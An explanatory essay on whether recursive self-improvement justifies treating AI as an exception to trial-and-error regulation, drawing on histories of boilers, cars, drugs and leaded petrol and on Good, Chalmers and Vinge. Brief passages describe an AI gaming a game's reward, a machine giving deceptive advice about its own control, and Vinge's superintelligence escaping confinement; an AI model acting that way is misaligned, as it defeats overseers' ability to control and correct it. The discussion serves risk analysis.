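# Self-improving AI and the speed of progress as reasons to treat AI differently from other technologies

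## Why would someone who favours new technology make an exception for AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought. Designing AI is work of that kind, so an AI system can help build its successor. The British mathematician I. J. Good drew attention to this in 1965, and it has since become one of the main reasons people who generally welcome new technology treat AI as a special case. Their view, the *AI exception*, is that AI warrants precautions they would not ask for with other inventions.

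### The optimist's default rule

Technology optimists usually advise allowing an invention and correcting problems as they appear. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, defends this approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that an invention will do no harm. Under his rule, anyone may experiment by default, and whoever wants a restriction has to make the case for it. He argues that people find out which risks are real only by using a technology, and that a society that plans for every worst case misses out on the greatest benefits.

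Those lost best cases are easy to overlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known advocates of caution about AI, once felt this so strongly that any talk of "risks as well as benefits" put him on his guard. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, took drug approval as his example. The sedative thalidomide, which never went on general sale in the United States, caused malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide and only 17 there. But by an estimate he cited, slow American approval prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000, by holding back drugs that turn out to work. (A reader objected under the essay that the estimate leaves out all the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because the regulator exists. That is a fair complaint, and it shows how hard the sum is to do.)

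The default rule allows exceptions. Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments rightly restrict. An optimist can therefore consistently make an exception for AI if it meets these conditions. AI meets some more clearly than others, since the harms people fear most would be catastrophic and irreversible, but their probability is disputed, and Thierer counts a distant or unclear timeline against precaution. Self-improvement matters because it affects the timeline. If AI could go from manageable to unmanageable faster than a legislature can act, a government that waited for the danger to become immediate would act too late.

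### Optimists who make the exception

Yudkowsky's first exception was not for AI. He grew up siding with the scientists and engineers against the people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. His doubts began in 1997 or 1998, over molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. Fellow enthusiasts were assuring each other that defence against such machines would be easy. He thought this foolish, since attack had beaten defence ever since 1945 and nobody could secure even a computer network. From there he came to see human survival as at stake, and he concluded that the world should develop AI as fast as possible, so as to have it before nanotechnology. (He later regarded this as a mistake.)

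In the comments, a reader named Lara Foster contrasted AI with nanotechnology. She expected a nanotechnology accident to poison a water supply, kill several thousand people and bring on heavy regulation. The harm would be terrible, but the default rule would be working as it should. With a recursively improving AI, she wrote, the problems might become obvious only after it had become far more intelligent than the people watching it. Another reader answered that a nanomachine able to copy itself every six minutes would multiply a thousandfold in an hour, which also leaves no time for regulation. This is a good reply, because both readers feared growth that compounds faster than people can respond, and AI is not the only technology that might grow that way.

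Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, gave a different reason in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He began with the case against delay. The past century's gains in life expectancy far exceed the losses of both world wars, so postponing progress by even a decade does great harm. He also endorsed a form of the default rule, in which version N of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it. The fix takes deliberate effort, though. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

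He argued that AI may leave no one alive to develop the next version of the technology. He saw it as a new type of mind that could overtake humanity, and compared its arrival with humans surpassing monkeys rather than with the printing press or the telephone, as others do. Parts of civilisation would survive a nuclear war or the worst climate change and could rebuild, but a hostile superintelligent AI might leave no survivors. He also feared that, even without extinction, AI surveillance would let a totalitarian government hold power for ever. His concerns about irreversible harm and a mind stronger than ours would apply even if AI systems never designed their successors.

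Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives self-improvement as one reason for his fear of AI. In a speech to a conference in Berkeley, published in October 2025 in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), he called himself "a true technology optimist" but said he was also "deeply afraid". By optimism he meant chiefly that he expected the technology to advance very far very soon, though he was also hopeful about controlling it. One of his fears was that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He recalled a program that OpenAI had trained to race a boat in a video game, but which kept circling through a high-scoring barrel instead, setting the boat on fire each time. Another fear was that he could see a path to AI systems designing their successors. He said that AI had been useless for AI development a few years earlier,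 had then sped up programmers slightly, and by 2025 was improving "bits of the next AI", though this was not yet self-improving AI.

Seven months later, Clark (2026) went further in *Import AI 455*, putting the chance at over 60 percent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. He doubted that society was ready. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also an optimist about technology and has written a long essay on the good that AI could do. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the feedback loop had already started, and that it was deeply unclear whether social and political systems were mature enough for what would follow. Both men run a company that gains when people believe AI is powerful, which is a reason to check their claims against other evidence. Amodei asks for a modest exception, with limited rules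 for now and stronger ones only if stronger evidence of danger appears.

### The argument in numbered premises

Put together from these writers, the argument from self-improvement runs as follows.

1. Earlier inventions became safe through slow adaptation. People used them, harms appeared, and safeguards followed.
2. AI can help to improve AI.
3. AI's capabilities could therefore grow faster than society adapts.
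4. Some of the resulting harms would be irreversible.
5. AI therefore needs precautions in advance.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, gave the usual illustration of premise 1, that people invented the fire extinguisher after making mistakes with fire, and the seat belt after making mistakes with cars. The *adaptation lag* is the time between a technology's spread and the rules, habits and safeguards that reduce its harms. Tegmark considered learning from mistakes an awful strategy for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, because one mistake would be too many. The Roots of Progress, a blog that champions technological progress, also uses the seat belt comparison, but to present AI safety as ordinary good engineering of the kind almost any new technology needs. On that view, an optimist can take AI's risks seriously without making an exception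 for AI.

Premise 2 concerns *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. People use the term loosely. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic reported signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. That contribution could be small or large, and humans could still be doing most of the thinking. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, described a model that builds a better model, which builds a better one in turn. Clark's forecast is stricter because it involves no humans. Signs that AI is speeding up research are not yet evidence that it can improve itself without them.

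Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. An *intelligence explosion* is accelerating AI progress, driven by recursive self-improvement, that compresses years of progress into months or less. A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that is too fast for people to respond while it happens. The argument requires neither. The default rule works if the adaptation lag is shorter than the time AI takes to go from its first serious harms to irreparable ones, and fails if the lag is longer, even if that progression takes years.

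The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Its basic argument is that AI went from worse than a child to expert in many fields within a few years, and that the gap between expert and better than any human is smaller, as it was in chess and Go. This argument does not depend on self-improvement, which the post gives as a reason the gap might be even shorter. So premise 3 could be true even if premise 2 contributes little to it.

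In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, the applications built on them, and the adoption of those applications each advance at their own pace. They therefore expect large economic and social effects to take decades, even if methods improve rapidly in the laboratory. Whether this supports treating AI like other technologies depends on the harm in question, since a failure inside the laboratory or an attack by one capable user could happen before AI is widely adopted.

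A simple calculation by Clark gives some support to Premise 4. Suppose a method for keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions is 99.9 percent accurate, and each generation of AI builds the next. If errors carry over, the accuracy after *n* generations is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 95 percent after 50 generations and about 61 percent after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. With ordinary products, engineers study and fix the faults of one model before they build the next. They would lose that chance if AI systems built their successors without people, or too fast for people to keep up. Self-improvement could therefore defeat trial and error in a second way, in addition to speeding up progress.

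Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires precautions that work and whose benefits justify their burdens. In the follow-up essay *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposed legal liability first, and then a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale computing hardware. The pause would be far more burdensome than liability, so an argument strong enough to justify liability may fall well short of justifying the pause. Anyone who takes the default rule seriously will require a stronger case for a more burdensome precaution.

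### How fast, and how concentrated

The economist Robin Hanson, the best-known critic of the argument, accepts its form. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he held that people should normally wait for problems to show themselves before working on them, but he allowed for exceptions. Of the case for early work on AI, he said, "Mostly it comes down to arguments that this is an exception." Neither he nor Yudkowsky disputes the default rule, and both think it has exceptions. They disagree about whether AI qualifies as one.

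Hanson had in mind *foom*, a term familiar from *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It means a local hard takeoff, in which one small project overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson granted that early action makes sense for anyone who expects this, because nothing can be done once it starts, but he thought it unlikely. Foom combines two claims, that AI improves very fast and that the improvement happens in one place, and either could be true without the other.

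| | Concentrated: one developer far ahead | Diffuse: many developers close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast: quicker than society adapts** | Foom: one project's AI improves itself within weeks and overtakes everyone | Rival AI companies automate their research at about the same time, and none gets far ahead |
| **Slow: society keeps up** | Standard Oil: a monopoly that grew over decades, so that government had time to break it up | Electricity: many suppliers and users, with safety rules following as it spread |

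*Gradual progress*, meaning improvement in many small steps without jumps, does not by itself put AI in the lower row, because a hundred small steps in a month would still be very fast. *Diffuse progress*, meaning improvement shared by many competing developers and users, puts AI in the right-hand column. The industry that Clark surveyed in May 2026 looks more like that column than the left one. OpenAI was aiming for an automated research intern by September, Anthropic was publishing work on automated safety researchers, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research.

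The five numbered steps don't depend on concentration. If they hold, they hold in both cells of the upper row, and evidence that many companies are advancing side by side does not refute them. Concentration does change the kind of harm to expect and the remedy to choose. Entrusting dangerous AI to a single careful developer might slow the race, but it would move the world into the left-hand column. Buterin once polled his followers on a choice like this, asking whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. They voted overwhelmingly for delay on all three platforms he used, whichever monopolist he proposed.

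Hanson remarked that by 2019 many of the people worried about AI had distanced themselves from foom, and that he had not heard as many other reasons for starting early. The obvious candidate is fast progress spread across many developers.

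## Were earlier inventions really made safe by slow adaptation, and how long did it take?

The argument's first premise is that slow adaptation made earlier inventions safe. The usual examples, fire extinguishers and seat belts, tend to be cited without dates or death rates. The histories of steam boilers, motor cars, medicines and leaded petrol are better documented. The premise holds badly for leaded petrol but fairly well for boilers, cars and medicines, although many thousands of people died while those were being made safer.

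### Steam boilers

Steamboats opened up the rivers of the American interior in the early nineteenth century, but their boilers kept exploding. By one estimate, the explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed a weak safety act in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852. In the traditional account, the deaths continued until the government regulated the industry.

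Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, checked that account by comparing the number of explosions with the distance people travelled. By their figures, the rate on the western rivers fell by 80 percent before the stronger act was passed, from an average of about 0.045 explosions per million person-miles in 1825–29 to about 0.009 in 1847–51.

Much of the improvement came from anonymous craftsmen making small changes. Boats usually exploded at or near a dock, because they kept up steam while passengers boarded, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level dropped, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. The "doctor pump", which worked while the boat stood still, solved this. (Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together, but not why.)

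Research also helped, but slowly. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed some 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its team ran experiments from 1831 to 1836, including blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 copies of the report as a separate work, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a printing of 10,000 copies.

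The 1838 act followed the loss of the *Moselle*, which killed 151 people near Cincinnati. It required inspections but did not specify what inspectors should check, and an inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Langlois and his co-authors found no measurable effect. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had nothing to pay them with.

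Under the 1852 act, inspectors paid by the government licensed engineers and tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Explosions per mile were about 65 percent lower afterwards, after adjusting for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding, though something else may have changed at the same time. Langlois and colleagues also projected the old trend forward to 1860 and got 0.0037 explosions per million person-miles, still well above the actual 1853 rate of 0.0022. So the improvement seems to have been coming anyway, but the act seems to have brought it forward by at least several years.

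Deaths from explosions rose even as the death rate per mile travelled fell. Multiplying the death rates by the miles travelled gives about 90 deaths on these rivers in 1825–29 and more than 800 in 1847–51. Travel had grown about seventeenfold, and each explosion killed more people, probably because boats were larger and fuller.

On land, insurers had to pay for boiler explosions, so they had a reason to help prevent them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded while carrying released prisoners of war. From 1879 the company supervised the construction of boilers and wrote a standard for them, according to Sniderman's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*. Even so, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. The state adopted boiler rules in 1908, Design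 World reports, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the first edition of its Boiler Code. Some manufacturers opposed the code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* quotes a Philadelphia engineer who complained of propaganda for state control and accused the society of sabotaging his company.

### Motor cars

The death rate on American roads was 24.08 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1921, 5.50 in 1966 and 1.26 in 2023, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 for 2025. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which introduced federal safety standards for new cars. The death rate fell by 77 percent in the 45 years before the act and by another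 77 percent in the 57 years after it.

There is at least some evidence that the act helped, because the rate's long decline had stalled by the time it passed and resumed afterward. The rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, then fell to 3.25 over the next ten years. Some of that drop has other causes, since the rate fell by a seventh in 1974 alone, the year of a fuel shortage and a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour.

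The earlier 77 percent must have come from other people. Manufacturers built better brakes and bodies, engineers built better roads, states licensed drivers, and drivers and pedestrians adapted to traffic. The death figures alone don't show how much each group contributed.

As with steamboats, growth in car use outweighed the gains in safety for decades. Americans drove about seventeen times as far in 1966 as in 1921, and yearly road deaths rose from 13,253 to 50,894. Deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972. By 2023 they had fallen to 40,901, although people were driving more than two and a half times as far as in 1972.

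### Medicines

In 1937 Massengill, a Tennessee company, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance, and by September the company had shipped 240 gallons, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* recounts. Reports of deaths began in October.

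No law required a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", a term reserved for drugs containing ethanol, and it contained none. Inspectors recovered all but about six gallons, but the medicine patients had already drunk killed over 100 people, many of them children, according to the FDA. Congress then passed a drug bill that had been stalled there for five years, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938.

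*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* explains that the new law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. This complicates the use of medicine as an example of the default rule's success, because people learned by trial and error that they shouldn't test new drugs on the whole public, and they replaced the rule with something close to the precautionary principle. Trials continued, but on small groups under supervision.

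The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and stayed on the market for four years, partly because the harm appeared months after a woman took it, in her baby. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used the 1938 law to keep it off the market, which is why so few of its victims were American. Congress tightened the rules again in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to show that a drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. The estimate Yudkowsky cited of lives lost to slow approval suggests that such a correction can go too far.

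### Leaded petrol

General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that the lead compound tetraethyl lead made engines run better, Michigan Public (2021) reports. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. The US Assistant Surgeon General issued a public warning almost as soon as the leaded fuel went on sale, according to The Drive. Workers making the additive died in 1924, and by the spring of 1925 newspapers were presenting the issue as a conflict between public health and industrial progress, according to the environmental news site EHN.

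The critics of leaded gasoline suspected it was harmful but had no data. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* dates the first clinical studies showing harm in humans to 1969, more than four decades after the critics' warnings. Meanwhile, companies with a stake in lead, including General Motors, funded studies to make the fuel look safe, according to Green Car Reports.

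The first large effort to remove lead from petrol began in the United States in 1975, as a side effect of limits on other pollutants. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet those limits, and lead fouled the converters. Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986. Sales for American cars ended in January 1996, and Algeria used up the world's last stocks in July 2021. The United Nations estimates that the worldwide phase-out has prevented more than 1.2 million premature deaths, which also gives a rough indication of the harm caused by the delay.

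The adaptation lag in each case depends on the dates chosen. The table counts from first use to the main legal correction.

| | In use | Early warning | Main legal correction | Adaptation lag | Who did the correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | By 1816 | 1824: 13 die in New York harbour | 1852 act | At least 36 years | Craftsmen and engineers, then regulators |
| Motor cars, US | By 1900 | 1909: highest death rate per mile | 1966 act | At least 66 years | Manufacturers, road builders and users, then regulators |
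| Elixir Sulfanilamide | September 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 act | 9 months | Regulators, after a public outcry |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1962 amendments | 5 years | Doctors and regulators |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1923 | 1924: workers die | Phase-out, 1975 to 1996 | 52 years to the start, 73 to the end | Regulators, at first to protect catalytic converters |

The nine months for the elixir understate how long the change took, because American companies had been legally selling untested medicines for decades and reformers had drafted the new law before the disaster. The lag for boilers, on the other hand, overstates the delay, because boats had been getting safer for a generation before 1852. Courts rarely appear in the last column. On the rivers, at least, people had a legal right to sue but seldom did.

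### Slow adoption bought time

Lags of several decades were bearable partly because the technologies themselves took decades to spread. Electric motors are the best-studied example. In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine turned iron shafts along the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Factories first used electric motors in about 1883, but for years owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that motors supplied about 78 percent of the power for driving machinery by 1929, about 45 years later.

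The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright attributed the delay to factory owners' reluctance to scrap plants that still worked. Giving every machine its own motor allowed light, single-storey factories laid out so that materials flowed through them, but this was worthwhile mainly in new buildings. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright found that output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

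Technologies have also been slow to cross borders. Studying 15 technologies in 166 countries, Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, and their average was 41 years. It conceals a steep decline, from about 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to about 15 for those invented after 2000. Electricity took 49 years, cars 39, the internet 6 and fourth-generation mobile networks 2. (The most recent figures rest on a few mobile-phone technologies, which people could use as soon as a company had put up masts, so they may not carry over to other inventions.)

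These are *adoption lags*, the time between an invention and its arrival in a country. They differ from the adaptation lag, but the two interact. A country that received cars 39 years late could copy the brakes, traffic rules and licences that other countries had developed after people had died. Slow adoption also limited how many people an uncorrected fault could affect. If technologies now spread faster and correction doesn't speed up to match, more of the harm will happen before the faults are corrected. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will take decades to transform the economy depends on adoption staying slow.

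### Two theories of correction

Two books from the 1980s give opposing accounts of these histories. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that safety comes mostly from trial and error. He contrasted *resilience*, which means coping with harms as they appear through many small trials, with *anticipation*, which means preventing errors by centrally controlling what anyone may try. He thought modern governments were drifting towards "trial without error", which gives up undiscovered benefits, including improvements in safety. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail.

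According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky accepted anticipation when people can both predict a danger and know what to do about it. The yearly pressure test for boilers meets that standard, since people could predict that boilers would burst and inspectors knew how to find the weak ones. Testing drugs before sale meets it too. Wildavsky would have expected the long improvement in boilers before 1852.

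Short, a sociologist, raised two objections that the case of lead supports. One is that scientists often discover hazards through deliberate monitoring, which governments have to organise and pay for, so ordinary use of a product may never reveal them. The other is that Wildavsky overlooked fairness when he added up benefits and harms across society. People who suffer from others' errors, such as the children who breathed leaded exhaust over fifty years, have little reason to be content with a good total.

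*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had earlier described another exception. It argued that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. This can conflict with the test in Wildavsky's 1988 book when a danger is both irrecoverable and poorly understood. The article favors anticipation, while the book favors resilience because precautions against a danger nobody understands may do more harm than good. Many people think they are in roughly this position with AI, so Wildavsky can be quoted on either side.

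David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because people and institutions organize themselves around a technology, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it as it is.

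Lead follows this pattern closely, but boilers and medicines show that the dilemma is a matter of degree. Late control is hard, but it is sometimes achieved. Some manufacturers opposed the boiler code and lost, western shipowners wanted better inspections (at the government's expense), and more than 100 deaths were enough to end years of delay on a drug bill.

### Four conditions for trial and error

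Together, the histories and theories suggest that trial and error works when failures are survivable, people notice them, the technology changes slowly enough to study, and the people it harms have some power over it.

Wildavsky and Weiner argue that people can learn from failures only if they survive them. The steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people, but the country could still hold an inquiry. All the histories here meet this condition, but only survivors write histories, so the record is weak evidence that future failures will be survivable too. Fast self-improvement would not break the condition by itself, since a system that improved overnight and still couldn't do much damage would be no threat. But speed shortens the time between the first failures people can survive and the first they can't, which gives them fewer chances to learn.

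People notice a bursting boiler at once, but it takes years of data to establish that lead has slightly lowered the intelligence of a generation of children. Thalidomide's harms fell between these two. People would notice sudden, obvious harms from AI however fast it improved. But if a harm took years to establish, developers might by then have replaced the system that caused it several times. Fast self-improvement would therefore make it harder to notice such harms in time, especially if fewer people were watching each new version.

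Slow adaptation depends on a technology continuing to fail in much the same ways, and this is the condition that fast self-improvement breaks most directly. The western steamboat engine had settled into a standard form by the end of the 1830s, so experiments the Franklin Institute finished in 1836 could still help an engineer who first read about them in 1849. If the boats of 1849 had run on a new principle, those experiments would have been of only historical interest. Car makers changed their models constantly and roads still became safer, but new models crashed in much the same ways as old ones. Whether lessons from one generation of AI apply to the next is therefore at least as important as how quickly the generations follow one another.

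Power was most clearly missing in the case of lead, since the children it harmed had no vote, no lawsuit and no evidence. Steamboat passengers had a right to sue but seldom anyone worth suing, and it was Congress that helped them. Someone who shares the loss can also hold the power, as the Hartford's insurers did. Faster AI progress alone would leave voters, courts and insurers with their current powers but less time to use them. A developer far ahead of everyone else might be able to ignore them altogether, but that danger comes from the concentration of the improvement and would exist even if the improvement were slow.

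## What did Good mean by the last invention, and how did hard takeoff follow from it?

I. J. Good did not expect thinking machines to be as stable as steamboat boilers, which changed slowly enough for old lessons to stay useful. He was a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. He thought the first machine cleverer than its makers would be the last one people had to design. In the summary of his best-known paper on the subject, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he wrote that machines would design all later machines, and he did not guess on what principles.

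### One paragraph, five steps

The argument fits in a single paragraph, but it is easier to examine in steps.

1. An *ultraintelligent machine* is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines even better than itself.
4. That would set off an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
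5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By Good's definition, the machine beats people at everything, including designing machines, so a sceptic can only ask whether anyone could build it. Step 3 relies on a point Good left to the reader. People built the first machine, so a machine that is better at design than people should be able to improve on what they built, including itself. Step 4 is a much bigger jump, because an explosion takes a long run of improvements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that this repetition is only implicit in what Good wrote. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

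The definition also starts with a machine already far above human level. Good thought that getting there might be mostly a matter of money. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. The film-maker James Barrat quotes this passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good was guessing that the gap between human and far superhuman ability is small, and the Astral Codex Ten post made a similar guess six decades later.

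### From survival to extinction

Good meant the phrase "last invention" optimistically, though it sounds ominous now. He had described the same explosion six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). In that account, people hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Even then, he thought this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

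By 1965 that worry had shrunk to the proviso about docility, which later writers often leave out. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both quote the paragraph and stop just before the proviso. In it, Good said that the machine would have to tell people how to control it. This takes for granted much of what they would be asking for, because a machine docile enough to give honest advice about its own control is already largely under control. If it weren't docile, its less intelligent owners might not notice that the advice was bad.

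Good still wanted the machine built soon. His paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The paper grew out of talks he gave from October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and Barrat believes he was thinking of the arms race, war and pollution as problems too hard for people to solve unaided. In a 1962 book chapter, Good predicted that intelligent machines would cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing cheap robots. He thought the machines could also suggest political and economic remedies, and would need to, to compensate for the problems they had caused. This follows the optimist's default rule, except that the technology would supply its own safeguards.

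Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, and Barrat got a copy of it from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

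All the evidence for this reversal comes through Barrat, who was writing a book about AI as a threat to humanity. But Pendleton remembered, before she found the document, that Good had changed his mind, and the passage Barrat prints is unambiguous. The passage contains no new argument about machines. In 1965 Good had imagined people building a docile machine in time to save themselves, but by 1998 he thought rival countries would race to build the machine whether or not it was docile. So Good, who originated the argument, ended up somewhere near the AI exception, but he seems to have doubted that anyone could act on it.

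### The assumption that carries the weight

Chalmers took the jump in step 4 and spelled out what it needs. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
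3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualifier "absent defeaters", by which he meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. War or a decision not to build them could be a defeater. A government ban on the research would therefore count as a defeater rather than a counterexample to the argument. Good had not stated this condition when he moved from what a machine *could* design to what *would* happen.

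To assess the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers asked whether people would build AI by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible because, as he pointed out, having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software might not be extendible either, because making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, in which a program improves by training, looks much more promising. Once it had produced AI, developers could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

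The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. If people build a system somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and that system can build one more intelligent than itself by a similar margin, and so on, the result after enough generations is AI++. This works only if a more intelligent designer can always produce a correspondingly more intelligent design. Chalmers named this assumption the *proportionality thesis* and called it the most crucial one in the argument.

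How far intelligence rises depends on whether the percentage gain stays constant or shrinks with each generation. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, since 1.1 to the power 49 is about 107. Chalmers also considered a case in which a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains compound to about 21 percent in total, however many generations follow. The first gain is 10 percent in both cases, so a person who saw only that gain could not tell which case it belonged to.

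Chalmers also noted that the thesis might fail if intelligence has an upper limit not far above ours, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Whether gains look steady or shrinking can also depend on how intelligence is measured. Later critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, have focused on the assumption that growth will continue.

One of Chalmers's repairs makes the argument clearer by replacing a single quantity called intelligence with any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. His example is programming. If programming skill helps to build better programmers, it could grow explosively, and other abilities would rise with it to the extent that they are linked to it. He thought the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he doubted that every measure of intelligence would correlate with wisdom. This matters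 for the adaptation lag because the abilities that let a society notice a harm, agree on a rule and enforce it might not be among those that rise.

### Why the runaway might be quick

Neither Good's paragraph nor the proportionality thesis contains a date or a duration. Chalmers had to define "soon after" himself, and he chose "within decades". He thought "within years" would also be reasonable, for the separate reason that AI systems would run on hardware much faster than brains.

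The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, had been far bolder about time. Speaking at a symposium that NASA sponsored, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. (He would be surprised, he said, if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He also quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century, which it did not.)

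Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the real world, and animals mostly solve new problems no faster than it does. Humans can test solutions in their imagination, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such imagined tests at much higher speed would outpace humans as humans had outpaced animals. The change might come "in the blink of an eye", and its trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He asked what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and admitted that he could offer only analogies.

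Vinge did not expect the machine to be docile, as Good had required. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that it could be confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner would have almost two years to think for every minute the guards had, and would sooner or later come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge thought laws would fail too, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage in trade and war that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Five years later, Good gave the same reason for his own despair.

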